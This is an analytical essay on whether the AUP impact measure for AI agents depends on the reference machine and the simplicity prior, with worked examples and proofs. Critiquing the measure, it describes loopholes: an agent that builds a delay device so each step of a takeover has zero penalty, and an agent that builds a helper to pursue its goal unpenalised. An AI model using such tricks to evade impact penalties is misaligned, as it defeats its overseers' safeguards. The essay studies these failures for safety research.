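# Do universal impact measures depend on the reference machine and the goal prior?

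## Measuring impact by what goals remain achievable

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to each of an AI agent's actions according to how much the action changes the world. Designers scale this number and subtract it as a penalty from the score the agent maximises, so that the agent picks the less disruptive of two ways to do a job. Some impact measures count changes to objects, or count the states that an action makes unreachable. Others are based only on goals, and assign an action a large impact if it greatly changes what an agent could still achieve. They cover every goal that a computer program can express and give simpler goals more weight.

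In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Alex Turner (2018) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), the best-known measure of this family, and wrote that it captures a "universal notion of impact". But someone has to decide that simpler goals should get more weight, and someone has to pick a programming language, because a goal is simple or complicated only relative to one. Whether a measure that depends on these decisions can still be universal depends on how it works and on what "universal" means.

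### Why penalise impact

This approach is motivated by distrust of the agent's goal, since anyone who writes down an objective leaves things out, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to respect what is missing. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner assumes that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests, and investigates whether one can build smart agents of limited impact anyway. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a situation in which people give an agent a goal, it computes a policy and starts to follow it, they perhaps see it make a mess, and they correct it. He hopes this process goes well over time even though the goal was wrong at the start, which requires the early messes to be small enough to correct.

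*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the worry more precise with a formal result. It considers an agent that receives a proxy for the true reward, with a limited number of bits of information. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward brings about catastrophe, and it would do better to follow a policy chosen with no information about the reward. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities enough lets it beat the present level of performance even when the proxy has few bits. An impact penalty can be read as another attempt to avoid catastrophe while still improving on the present, since it leaves the agent's capabilities alone but penalises large uses of them.

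In a list of desiderata that he drew up before proposing AUP, Turner asked for an impact measure that is "value-agnostic", meaning that it makes no reference to human values. He argued that impact measures are worth having mainly in case we fail to teach an AI human values, and a penalty that relied on learned values would tend to fail in the same cases. But Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, said on an earlier episode of AXRP (2021) that a measure both value-agnostic and useful is probably impossible.

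### Attainable utility and the AUP penalty

In AUP, time runs in steps, and at each step the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. The ordered record of these actions and observations is the action-observation history. A goal is a function *u* that gives every such history a score between 0 and 1. For example, one goal scores 1 if the last camera image contains a red pixel and 0 if not. Another scores the fraction of steps on which the thermometer showed less than 20 degrees, and a third scores 1 if the agent has turned left exactly seven times and 0 if not. Turner allows every computable goal that gives the empty history a score of 0. If someone switches the agent off, its history from then on is empty, so it scores 0 on every goal.

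The attainable utility of a goal is the expected score the agent could reach on that goal by pursuing it optimally from now on. The agent calculates this over a fixed number of future steps, using its own model of the world, which gives a probability for each next observation. Starting at the last step, it considers every possible history up to that point, computes each action's average score over the possible final observations, and picks the action with the highest average. It carries that value back one step and repeats the process until it reaches the present. The score counts only what happens from the present onward. Turner compares this distinction to the difference between the dollars a person has and the further dollars that person could get within a year by acting as well as possible.

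Impact is then change in attainable utility. Strictly one would want the change in what humans can achieve, but that is complicated, and Turner uses the agent's own attainable utilities as a stand-in. The comparison is always with the null action, which is the agent's "do nothing" option and which he writes ∅. With Q(u, a) for the expected attainable utility of goal *u* after action *a*, the penalty is

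    Penalty(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × | Q(u, ∅) − Q(u, a) |

where the sum runs over all computable goals and ℓ(u) is a length, so that each additional bit of length halves the weight of a goal. The weights taken together are the goal prior.

The formula takes absolute values, so it penalizes an agent for acquiring resources that bring goals within reach as much as for making goals harder to achieve. Turner has the agent compare two futures, one in which it follows its plan up to and including the action and then waits, and another in which it starts waiting one action earlier. The agent computes the attainable utilities at the end of the plan's period, to catch slow consequences. Turner suggests also computing the difference immediately after the action and using the larger of the two as the penalty, which catches changes that fade before the period ends.

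A raw penalty of, say, 0.003 means nothing by itself, and so Turner fixes a unit. He imagines a device that, on a signal from the agent, spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. Sending the signal is the reference action, a small and harmless action whose penalty serves as the unit of impact. The designers choose a budget N, a whole number, and the agent pays

    scaled penalty(a) = Penalty(a) / (N × Penalty(reference action))

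for each action in its plan. It maximises the score on its own goal minus the sum of these charges. Turner recommends starting with a small N and raising it only until the agent becomes useful.

The agent therefore never chooses an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1. Its own goal gives it a utility of at most 1, so any plan that contains such an action scores below zero. Later actions can't offset the penalty, because penalties are absolute values and only add up. Doing nothing incurs no penalty and scores at least zero, so the agent prefers it. Turner uses this fact to block actions by giving them a flat penalty of 1.01. He applies it to any action that the agent expects to inflate the unit, and to every action except the null action if the reference action's own penalty is ever 0. To keep the unit small, he would also take the smallest non-zero penalty among some fifty similar actions,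 and the smallest that the agent has ever computed.

In an invented example, a delivery robot scores 1 for bringing a parcel to a desk and 0 otherwise. Only two goals enter the penalty. One scores 1 if a vase is still standing at the end, and has length 2 and so weight 1/4. The other scores 1 if the robot reaches the far end of a long hall, and has length 3 and so weight 1/8. (Real goals would be far longer.) If the robot does nothing, it could keep the vase standing with certainty, and its battery gives it a 0.8 chance of reaching the end of the hall. Making one paperclip lowers that chance to 0.79 and leaves the vase alone, so the unit of impact is 1/8 × 0.01 = 0.00125. With a budget of N = 80, the robot divides every penalty by 80 × 0.00125 = 0.1.

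| Action | Attainable "vase" | Attainable "hall" | Penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver by the short way, through the vase | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Deliver by the long way round | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Plug into the charger | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The robot rejects the short route because its penalty of 2.5 exceeds the delivery reward of 1. The long route drains the battery and incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the robot takes it for a net reward of 0.5. The measure also penalizes recharging, because recharging makes the robot more able than it would have been.

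Everything in the table depends on the weights 1/4 and 1/8, which come from lengths made up for the example. Turner's own worked examples use three or four equally weighted goals instead of the factor 2^(−ℓ(u)). In one of them, an agent whose job is to paint a square can spill paint onto it or walk into a closet through a one-way door. With four goals weighted 1/4 each, spilling paint has a raw penalty of 1/4 and entering the closet has one of 1/2, and the agent paints the square. *Towards a New Impact Measure* does not define ℓ or name a machine or programming language in which to measure length. It mentions Kolmogorov complexity once, in an informal argument that the measure is robust. ℓ(u) is most naturally read as the length of the shortest program that computes *u*, which leaves the measure incomplete until someone specifies a machine to run the programs.

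### Program length and the reference machine

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with one fixed procedure. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, advise readers new to the theory to picture a program in a general-purpose language such as C or Java. A universal Turing machine can imitate all the others. Given the number that identifies a machine and an input, it returns what that machine would have returned, much as a Python interpreter can run any Python program. There are infinitely many universal machines, just as there are infinitely many possible programming languages. The reference machine is the universal machine whose programs are used to measure how complex a goal is.

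No valid program may be the beginning of another. A set of programs that meets this condition is called prefix-free, and the machine can detect where each program ends without an end marker. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the set 0, 10, 110, 111 as an example. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and raising 1/2 to the power of each length and adding the results gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Bédard also proves Kraft's inequality, which states that this sum never exceeds 1 for a prefix-free set.

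Turner's proof that the AUP penalty always lies between 0 and 1 relies on an assumption he does not mention, that the goals' weights add up to at most 1. He observes only that the penalty is a weighted sum of differences that each lie between 0 and 1. If programs are prefix-free, the assumption holds by Kraft's inequality, since each goal has its own shortest program. Otherwise the weights might add up to more than 1. There are 2^n bit strings of length n, and if each were the shortest program for a different goal, with weight 2^(−n), every length would contribute 1 and the sum would be infinite.

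The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine. For a string, this means a program that prints the string and halts. A goal u is a function on infinitely many possible histories, so no program can print it in full. A finite program can still compute it by taking a history and a desired precision and returning the score to within that precision. K(u) is the length of the shortest such program. A goal prior that gives each goal the weight 2^(−K(u)) is a simplicity prior, and AUP uses this prior when ℓ is read as K.

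What happens to K if one picks another machine? The standard answer is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. In the form that *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives it, for any two universal prefix-free machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

    | K_U(x) − K_V(x) | ≤ c

where c depends on U and V and not on x.

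The proof is easy to see with two programming languages. Suppose that U runs Python, V runs LISP, and someone has written a LISP interpreter in Python that takes 40,000 bits. Take the shortest LISP program for some object and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is a Python program for the same object, so the Python complexity is at most the LISP complexity plus 40,000. If a Python interpreter written in LISP takes 60,000 bits, the same step in the other direction shows that the LISP complexity is at most the Python complexity plus 60,000. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than 60,000 bits, whether the object is a short string, a novel or a goal. (The figures are invented; the argument needs only that both interpreters exist, and universality guarantees that.)

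The invariance theorem bounds the difference, but the bound can be large. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's supposition that "reasonable" machines would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. But unreasonable machines are easy to build. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make one from a machine whose shortest program for some string is very long. The new machine behaves like the old one except that, on one very short input, it runs that long program, so the string is simple on the new machine. The new machine is as universal as the old, and the theorem still holds between them, with a constant roughly as large as the built-in program.

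A margin of 60,000 bits either way hardly matters when compressing a file of a billion bits, but it matters for the simplicity prior, which gives the most weight to the goals with the shortest programs. For a goal of fifty bits, a margin that large leaves the weight almost unconstrained. *Complexity of (Universal) Turing Machines* (Zenil-Chavez, 2008) quotes Steve Gardner's remark, made on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, that for Bayesian inference the choice of a universal machine amounts to the choice of a prior. It adds that the possible constants are large enough to play a major role in practice. Much the same is true of AUP, where choosing the reference machine means choosing the goal prior, or at least which simplicity prior one gets.

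### What "universal" might mean

Three of Turner's desiderata for an impact measure bear on this. It should be "environment-agnostic", meaning that it works in any computable environment. He imagined a definition of impact on which humans, aliens and even intelligent patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, would agree. The measure should also be "representation-agnostic", or "ontology-invariant", so that an agent that describes its perceptions in different terms but does the same things calculates roughly the same impact. Finally, it should be a "natural kind", with a motivating concept that is "universal and crisply defined". In 2018 Turner marked AUP as meeting all three. By the following year he had stopped treating the list as a guide, as he wrote in a comment under Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019).

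These demands run together several claims that are worth keeping apart, because they could easily have different fates.

In the weakest sense, an impact measure is universal if it is defined in every computable environment. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) meets this condition almost by construction, because its formula uses only histories, a predictive model and goals, not features such as vases or grid squares that some environments might lack. AUP needs a reference machine to meet the condition, but any reference machine is sufficient.

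A stronger claim is that all observers agree on which actions have zero impact. Two engineers who build the same robot but use different reference machines may then assign different numbers to the broken vase, but they assign 0 to exactly the same actions. We can call a statement machine-invariant if it is true whichever universal machine serves as the reference machine, so the claim is that "this action has zero impact" is machine-invariant. This would be real but limited agreement, since it would not settle whether breaking a vase has less impact than paving over a continent.

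The strongest claim is that all observers agree on which of two actions has more impact, and by how much. AUP needs this claim to hold if it is to serve as a safeguard. The agent compares an action's penalty with N times the penalty of the reference action, so its decision depends on the ratio between them. If this ratio, the scaled penalty, is 0.9 on one reference machine and 1.1 on another, the same agent in the same room may take the action under the first but can never take it under the second. The remark about aliens also seems to require this level of agreement. Aliens who agreed with humans about which actions have no impact, but thought a paperclip had more impact than a meteor strike, would not share our notion of impact in any useful sense.

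Turner does not separate these claims. For universality, he relies on a theorem that an agent cannot change its ability to reach its own goal without changing its ability to reach some other goal. The theorem shows that the other ability changes, but not by how much.

The simplicity prior and its obvious replacement each face an objection.

The objection to the simplicity prior is that changing the reference machine can shift each goal's complexity by a different amount. Because a goal's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, a shift of a few bits changes the weight several-fold, which may be enough to reverse the order of two actions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that an additive constant in complexity likewise becomes a multiplicative constant in the universal prior of Solomonoff and Levin, a close relative of the simplicity prior.

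Giving every goal equal weight would seem to remove the need for a reference machine. The objection is that nearly all goals concern details nobody cares about, so the average over all of them can be the same for every action. A commenter in a 2019 forum thread, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, expected randomly drawn goals to mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules.

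## The case that a simplicity-weighted average is universal

Both objections concern the weights, and the usual defence of AUP is that the weights matter less than they seem to. The arguments for this are mostly Turner's, and they rely on different assumptions about the goal prior. Some require only that no goal has a weight of zero. Others work only if the prior has a particular shape, and the people who make them don't always mention this requirement.

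### Every computable goal counts

On any reference machine, every computable goal has a shortest program, so it has a positive weight in AUP's sum. The sum therefore includes the values of any person or alien species, provided a program could score them. AUP also avoids a problem with penalising changes to a list of valued objects, which is that the penalty misses whatever the designers forgot to list.

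In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner supports this with Theorem 1 ("no free attainable utility"). According to the theorem, if an action changes the attainable utility of the agent's own goal, compared with the null action, it also changes the attainable utility of at least one other computable goal.

His proof starts with an action that makes the agent's own goal more attainable. A goal's score depends on the agent's later actions and on what it observes. The agent controls its later actions whether or not it takes this one, so the gain must come from the observations. The action must make some observation that scores highly on the agent's goal more likely. Any other goal on which that observation scores highly also becomes more attainable, and surely there is such a goal. The argument is similar when the action makes the agent's goal less attainable.

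A commenter on the post found a gap in this argument. Turner never defines "high-scoring", and an action that makes a good observation more likely may also make a terrible one more likely, so the other goal's attainable utility need not rise. The commenter offered a simpler proof, using a goal that gives 1 to every history that continues with the action and 0 to every history that continues with the null action. Its attainable utility is 1 after the action and 0 after the null action. That proves the theorem as Turner stated it, although scoring for the penalty usually starts later, when the agent is waiting in both futures and this goal gives both the same value.

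A different construction, which halves every score the agent's own goal assigns, avoids that problem. The new goal is computable and scores the empty history 0, and it differs from the original because a goal whose attainable utility changes can't be 0 everywhere. Halving the scores also halves their averages and maxima, so an action that raises the original goal's attainable utility by 0.4 raises the new goal's by 0.2. The theorem therefore holds no matter when scoring starts. But the "other" goal it guarantees may be the agent's own goal in different units, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about anyone else's interests.

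The halving proof also shows that the theorem depends on which goals are in the set. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that the theorem can fail for a smaller set, even an infinite one. In his example, nobody can repair a broken vase or flowerpot, and the agent's own goal is to stand in a certain place. The penalty covers only the infinitely many goals that value intact vases and intact flowerpots in different proportions and give 0 to a world where both are broken. If both are already broken at the start, these goals all stay at 0 whatever the agent does, so no action has a penalty.

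Turner agreed, but thought there were informal reasons to expect the theorem to hold for many finite sets in the real world, because power helps with most goals. Including the opposite of every goal doesn't guarantee that the theorem holds either, though Turner says he first thought it did. His counterexample has four points in a row, A to D. An agent at A has three turns, so it can reach D only if it moves right on the first. Moving right instead of waiting therefore changes the attainable utility of "end at D", but the opposite goal, "end anywhere but D", is fully attainable either way.

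### What Theorem 1 shows about impact

Turner wrote that he had crisply defined opportunity cost (using up what other goals need) and instrumental convergence (the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources), and had "proved their universality". When Shah asked where the proof was, Turner named Theorem 1.

Shah read the theorem as showing only that the penalty biases the agent towards inaction. He compared AUP with a flat penalty of 1.01 on every action except the null action. He said the flat penalty satisfied every desideratum on Turner's list except being a natural kind, though he half-seriously found it more natural than AUP. The flat penalty is also universal in every sense relevant to the debate, because it works in any environment and observers can't disagree about which actions have zero impact or which of two actions has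 more. But an agent under it never acts, which nobody would want, so universality alone isn't enough to make an impact measure good.

Turner replied that the theorem rules out any clever complete plan that advances the agent's goal while changing nothing else, and that this "implies somewhat" that AUP measures impact in a universal way. Shah answered that if goals range over full histories, the theorem is "decidedly trivial". Such a large set of goals always includes one that fits the case at hand. Turner made a similar point about people on AXRP, noting that humanity trivially maximises the objective that gives 1 if the history of the universe turns out exactly as it did and 0 otherwise. He didn't think this made objectives a good language for describing human goals.

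Shah left open whether the theorem is more informative when goals depend only on what happens from the present onward, as they do in AUP. This restriction also bothered him because an agent whose goal is to do exactly five jumping jacks in the whole history of the universe would count as having done none, even if it had already done five. Turner suggested thinking of each goal as belonging to an alien who takes over the agent's body now and shouldn't get credit for someone else's jumping jacks. Shah said this basically convinced him that the point wasn't important, though it still felt somewhat weird.

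Another commenter thought the restriction left gaps in the coverage. Suppose I am playing Go online against a friend, and the agent replaces the friend with a simple Go program but leaves the friend's name on the screen. My ability to beat my friend has dropped sharply. But if a goal depends only on later screens, a game against the program can count as a game against my friend, so the goal's attainable utility needn't fall. Turner answered that a goal which really required the friend would include a check for him before giving a high score. The commenter replied that the check may well rely on the name, which the agent's action made unreliable. I think the commenter has the stronger argument, because "every computable goal" means every computable function of the agent's future record, and some things people value can disappear without any sign in that record.

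Within those limits, two observers with the same model of the world agree on which actions have zero impact, even if they use different reference machines. The penalty is a weighted sum of terms that are each at least 0, and every weight is positive, so the sum is 0 only if every term is 0. Changing the reference machine changes the weights but never makes one of them 0. The same result holds for any prior whose weights are all positive.

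Different reference machines may still give the same misleading penalty. Turner's claim was about complete plans, and a commenter's example suggests why that matters. Suppose an agent could seize control in 100 steps, and that control would help with every goal. It first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses (performs the null action) at least once in that time. It then compares each step of the takeover with a pause. It gains control at step 101 either way, because it is delayed by one step whether it pauses once or lets the device delay it. All attainable utilities are therefore equal, and each step of the takeover has a penalty of 0 on every reference machine.

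Covering a goal also doesn't guarantee that a change in the agent's ability to achieve it will add much to the penalty. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Turner's post imagined a world with three computable goals, A, B and R, where R is the agent's own goal and extremely complex. The penalty for becoming better at R is almost zero. The agent builds a powerful helper that pursues R but would switch to A if asked, so the agent's ability to achieve A is intact and its ability to achieve B has not grown. If R takes 300 bits to specify, then going from no chance of achieving it to certainty adds less than 10^(−90) to the penalty.

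### Power as a common currency

Although the weights matter a lot for R, Turner argues that they don't decide everything when impacts are large. Money, energy, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. An agent that gains them gets better at achieving almost all goals at once, and a reasonable average over goals should reflect that whatever the weights.

He makes this argument when discussing which goals to use in practice, since no real system can evaluate all computable goals. He conjectures that a few goals loosely related to cleaning and stacking pallets would be enough to make a factory robot move carefully. For advanced agents, he thinks a random set of goals would plausibly work, because the content of the goals may matter less than the fact that "there exists a common utility achievement currency of power".

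Turner gives two extreme cases. The first penalises only changes in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Making a paperclip barely changes that ability, while disabling the off-switch could change it a great deal. The second uses a single goal that scores 1 as long as nobody has deactivated the agent. That goal has nothing to do with human concerns, but Turner regards it as a direct measure of the agent's power. He therefore suspects that the full sum also captures shifts in power, even though most of its weight isn't on the complex goals people care about.

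In a later review of his own post, Turner said he would now present the argument in terms of the agent's own goal. In that version, seeking power is the worst part of goal-directed behaviour, so the agent should be penalised for becoming more able to achieve what it wants. This removes the need for a prior over goals, but agents with different goals then measure impact differently.

For the full sum, Turner divides the computable goals into three groups. Some give the same output for every history, except perhaps the empty one. Some are "weird", such as those that jump from 1 to 0 after one specific history. The rest give better scores for more effort. Because AUP scores only what comes after the plan, he expects an agent's resources and position to track how well it could do on each goal from there. He also expects the weird goals to penalise all non-null actions equally, so that dividing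 by the reference action's penalty smooths out their effect.

With some strong assumptions, one can work out what this would give. Suppose that each action a changes the agent's power by an amount r(a), and that the attainable utility of each goal u changes by s(u) × r(a), where s(u) is that goal's sensitivity to power. Writing w(u) for its weight,

    Penalty(a) = r(a) × Σ w(u) × s(u)

The sum on the right is the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent divides by the penalty of the reference action. This leaves the ratio of the two changes in power, which contains no weights. People with different reference machines would therefore agree on which of two actions has more impact and by how much. This is the strongest kind of universality, and this is the only argument for AUP that gives a reason to expect it.

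Weird goals interfere with the cancellation even if they behave as Turner expects, because adding the same amount to every penalty preserves the order of actions but changes the ratios between penalties. Suppose an action changes the agent's power 1,000 times as much as making a paperclip does, and the weird goals add the same amount to both penalties. If that amount is nine times the contribution from power to the paperclip's penalty, the ratio of the penalties falls from 1,000 to 1,009/10, or about 101. On another reference machine, where the weird goals have longer programs and add only as much as that contribution, the ratio is 1,001/2, or about 500. With a budget of N = 200, the scaled penalty is about 0.5 on the first machine and 2.5 on the second, so the agent may take the action under the first but never under the second.

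Treating power as a single quantity is also a strong assumption. In the delivery robot's world, charging the battery helps the robot reach the end of the hall but does nothing for the vase. Shah asked Turner whether breaking a vase counts as an opportunity cost, since it didn't feel like one to him. Turner said it does, though not a large one, because the agent gives up either a world with the vase in it or the energy needed to restore something similar. That seems right, but it means the penalty for breaking the vase depends mostly on the weight given to goals about vases. The argument from power is strongest for takeovers and weakest for the small side effects that usually serve as examples of impact.

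Turner's 2018 experiments provide little evidence here. He ran AUP in seven small grid worlds without a simplicity prior, using goals that each assigned 1 to one particular arrangement of the board. He was testing the idea of preserving attainable utility, and noted that none of the worlds required complicated goals. His later experiments with random goals are more relevant to the claim about power. Shah remained much more sceptical than Turner of informal reasoning about all computable goals, though he also said he couldn't be certain that any particular failure would occur.

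### Objective impacts have short descriptions

Turner adds an informal argument that uses the simplicity prior directly, because he doesn't think Theorem 1 is enough to make AUP robust. Suppose people judge an action to be objectively impactful. An objective judgment doesn't depend on complicated human values, so the reason for it presumably has low Kolmogorov complexity, many other goals share that reason, and the measure penalises the action substantially.

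Part of this can be made exact. Suppose a program of k bits can check a history for some feature, such as whether the lights still work, and that turning the check into a goal takes b more bits. That goal has a weight of at least 2^(−(k+b)). If an action changes its attainable utility by δ, then

    Penalty(a) ≥ 2^(−(k+b)) × δ

So the penalty for an action that greatly disturbs a simple feature can't be arbitrarily small. Longer goals that also depend on the feature may add to the penalty.

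Whether the penalty is substantial is another matter. Let the lights take 30 bits in all, and let the action change their goal's attainable utility by 0.5. This contributes about 4.7 × 10^(−10). Suppose that making a paperclip changes the attainable utility of some 20-bit goal by 0.001. It contributes about 9.5 × 10^(−10), twice as much. Other goals might restore the sensible order, but the argument gives no reason why they must. It shows that objective impacts have simple descriptions, and what the agent needs is the converse as well, that trivial changes don't. A rule about the colour of one pixel is very simple. (Krakovna has raised a related worry, that irrelevant goals will swamp the relevant ones.)

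If the argument were sound, it would give rough agreement on which actions have a large impact. That is more than agreement on which actions have zero impact, but less than agreement on the ratios between impacts. The argument assumes a simplicity prior, because a simple reason implies a substantial penalty only if simple goals get more weight.

### Agents that wouldn't care

In a later essay, Turner considered universality by comparing how events affect agents with different goals. He imagined robots called Pebblehoarders, who value collections of pebbles. If all the pebbles on their planet turn into obsidian, which they consider worthless, this matters a great deal to them but hardly at all to a human. Turner calls this value impact. If a meteor hits the planet, it matters to the Pebblehoarders and to any human there, because dying would prevent them from pursuing almost any goal. He calls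 this objective impact, meaning that it matters to agents in general who are in that place, whatever their goals.

One exception is an agent that values all outcomes equally and so has no reason to mind the meteor. Turner replied that humans aren't like this, that we are unlikely to meet or build such an agent because it wouldn't do much, and that such agents have "low measure under reasonable distributions", meaning that reasonable priors give their goals little total weight.

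A reader doubted that any robust line separates the two kinds of impact. Turner answered that a natural event matters either to a tiny share of agents or to nearly all of them, and that anything in between requires a contrivance, such as a device that switches off every agent whose goal has a code beginning with 0. If he is right, people with moderately different priors would still sort events the same way and agree at least on a coarse order, with the meteor above the pebbles. I am less sure that natural events never fall in between. Another reader gave the example of a non-transferable $100 voucher for a video game shop, which is useful for a fair number of goals and useless for many others.

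The claim about indifferent agents depends on which distribution is reasonable. If a prior draws each outcome's score independently and at random from the numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that any two outcomes get the same score is 0, so indifferent agents have measure 0. Under AUP's own simplicity prior, however, some indifferent agents may have among the largest weights. "Give 0 to the empty history and 1 to everything else" is about as short as a program can be. On a reference machine where it takes six bits, this one goal has a weight of 1/64, out of a total of at most 1 for all goals.

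This does no harm for most actions, because an indifferent goal adds nothing to the penalty of either the action or the reference action. But the goal gives 0 to the empty history, so its attainable utility changes whenever an action changes the chance of shutdown. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as a larger impact, relative to breaking a vase, on a machine where such goals have short descriptions than on one where they have long descriptions.

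### A bounded disagreement

A defender of AUP can also appeal to the invariance theorem. If the complexities of every goal on machines U and V differ by at most c bits, then each weight differs by a factor of at most 2^c. The penalty is a weighted sum of the same changes in attainable utility, so for every action

    2^(−c) × Penalty_V(a) ≤ Penalty_U(a) ≤ 2^c × Penalty_V(a)

The constant c is the same for all actions and all environments. Two observers therefore again agree on which impacts are zero, and c bounds how far they can disagree about the others, though a large c may make the bound too loose to be useful. The bound applies only if both observers use a simplicity prior.

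Dividing each penalty by a unit, the reference action's penalty, might then remove some of the remaining disagreement. Turner wanted the division to set a sensible scale that adjusts to how far ahead the agent looks and how much it owns, so that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware would have about the same impact budget as before. The division also corrects for some changes of machine, though he didn't have those in mind. If every goal's shortest program is 10 bits longer on U than on V, every penalty on U is 1,024 times smaller, the unit is also 1,024 times smaller, and the scaled penalties are identical. But the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that every program's length changes by the same amount, and dividing every penalty by the same number can't correct for changes that differ between goals.

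## How the choice of reference machine changes the measure

Dividing by the unit can even make the disagreement worse. The unit is itself a penalty, so a new reference machine changes it too, and not always in the same direction as the penalty being divided. In the worst case, with complexities that differ by up to c bits, an action's penalty rises by a factor of 2^c while the unit falls by the same factor, so

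    2^(−2c) × Scaled_V(a) ≤ Scaled_U(a) ≤ 2^(2c) × Scaled_V(a)

If c = 10 bits, raw penalties can differ by a factor of 1,024 and scaled penalties by a factor of about a million. Kolmogorov hoped the constant would be only hundreds of bits, but even at c = 200, scaled penalties can differ by a factor of about 10^120.

The worst case can occur. Suppose an action changes only one goal, which takes 5 bits on U and 15 on V, and the reference action changes only a different goal, which takes 15 bits on U and 5 on V. If the two changes are the same size, the action counts as 1,024 paperclips on U and 1/1,024 of a paperclip on V. Turner's precaution of taking the smallest penalty among fifty similar actions doesn't help if all fifty change the same goal.

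A loose bound doesn't prove that the machines people would actually use disagree this much. But the invariance theorem is less reassuring here than it looks, because what it guarantees depends on whether one chooses the machines or the object first. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the complexities per symbol converge if one fixes two machines and then studies longer and longer sequences, but that the difference between a single sequence's complexities can be "literally anything" if one fixes the sequence and then chooses the machines. With an impact measure, the goals are fixed first. A goal such as "the vase is still standing" doesn't get longer as the robot works, and its weight depends on which machine the designers pick.

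### One robot on two machines

A two-bit difference in program length can change what an agent does. Suppose the delivery robot can again reach the desk in two ways. The short way (action a) passes close to the vase and lowers the attainable utility of the goal "vase" by 0.6 and of "hall" by 0.1. The long way (action b) lowers them by 0.1 and 0.4. Making a paperclip lowers them by 0.02 and 0.05. None of these actions changes the attainable utility of any other goal. On machine U, the shortest program for "vase" has one bit and the shortest for "hall" has three, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On machine V, the lengths are swapped. The short way's penalty on U is 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.3125, and the other penalties are calculated the same way. The budget is N = 10.

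| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of "vase" and "hall" | 1/2, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/2 |
| Penalty of the short way (a) | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| Penalty of the long way (b) | 0.10 | 0.2125 |
| Penalty of making a paperclip | 0.01625 | 0.0275 |
| Scaled penalty of the short way | 1.92 | 0.45 |
| Scaled penalty of the long way | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The two robots have the same job, building and model of the world, but the short way has more impact than the long way on U and less on V. The robot on U can never take the short way, because that route's scaled penalty exceeds 1, so it goes the long way for a net reward of about 0.38. The robot on V may take either route and chooses the short one, which earns about 0.55 instead of 0.23.

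Tuning the budget doesn't fix this. If designers raise N gradually, as Turner advises, the robot on U starts delivering at N = 7 by the long way, and the short way stays forbidden up to N = 19. On V, the robot starts delivering at N = 5 by the short way, past the vase, and cautious designers would stop there. Raising N to 8 would allow the long way but still allow the short one, so no budget on V allows only the long way.

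Some verdicts in the example don't depend on the machine. The short way changes "vase" 30 times as much as making a paperclip does, and "hall" twice as much. The ratio of the short way's penalty to the paperclip's is a weighted average of these two numbers, so it lies between 2 and 30 whatever the weights, and with N = 10 the scaled penalty lies between 0.2 and 3. For the long way the two numbers are 5 and 8, so its scaled penalty lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The robot is therefore allowed to take the long way on every reference machine, as long as only these two goals change. Adding more goals can widen the range but not narrow it.

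### When the order of two actions can flip

The program lengths in the example are made up, but for almost any pair of actions one can build universal machines that reverse their order in this way. Let d(a, u) be the amount by which action a changes the attainable utility of goal u, compared with the null action. Suppose a changes the attainable utility of some goal u\* more than b does, and let g = d(a, u\*) − d(b, u\*) be the gap.

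We can build a new machine W from any universal machine U. If W's input is the single bit 0, it computes u\*. If the input starts with k ones, W skips them and runs the rest as a program for U. W accepts no other input. It is universal because it can run everything that U can, using k extra bits, and its programs are still prefix-free. On W, the goal u\* has weight 1/2, while every other goal's weight is 2^k times smaller than on U.

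On those other goals, b may change attainable utility more than a does, but by at most 1 each, and their weights on U add up to at most 1. So

    Penalty_W(a) − Penalty_W(b) ≥ g/2 − 2^(−k)

and the right-hand side is positive once

    k > 1 + log2(1/g)

W then ranks a above b regardless of the other goals. This takes three bits when the gap is 0.3 and eleven bits when it is 0.001.

Some definitions of a universal machine would exclude W, because they require the machine to output nothing unless its input begins by naming a machine to imitate. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that dropping this requirement does not change the class of possible priors over sequences.

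W can be quite close to U by the usual standard, the constant c between the two machines, even if it seems too contrived to take seriously. Moving from U to W shortens the program for u\* to one bit and lengthens every other goal's program by k bits, so c is the larger of k and K_U(u\*) − 1. If u\* takes 50 bits on U and the gap is 0.001, c is 49, well within Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits. Anyone who wants to allow only natural machines would therefore need some other reason to exclude W.

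Two actions, a and b, therefore rank in the same order under every reference machine if and only if one of them changes every goal at least as much as the other does. If each action changes some goal more than the other does, a ranks higher under some machine and b ranks higher under another. The condition is sufficient because positive weights can't reverse an inequality that holds for every goal.

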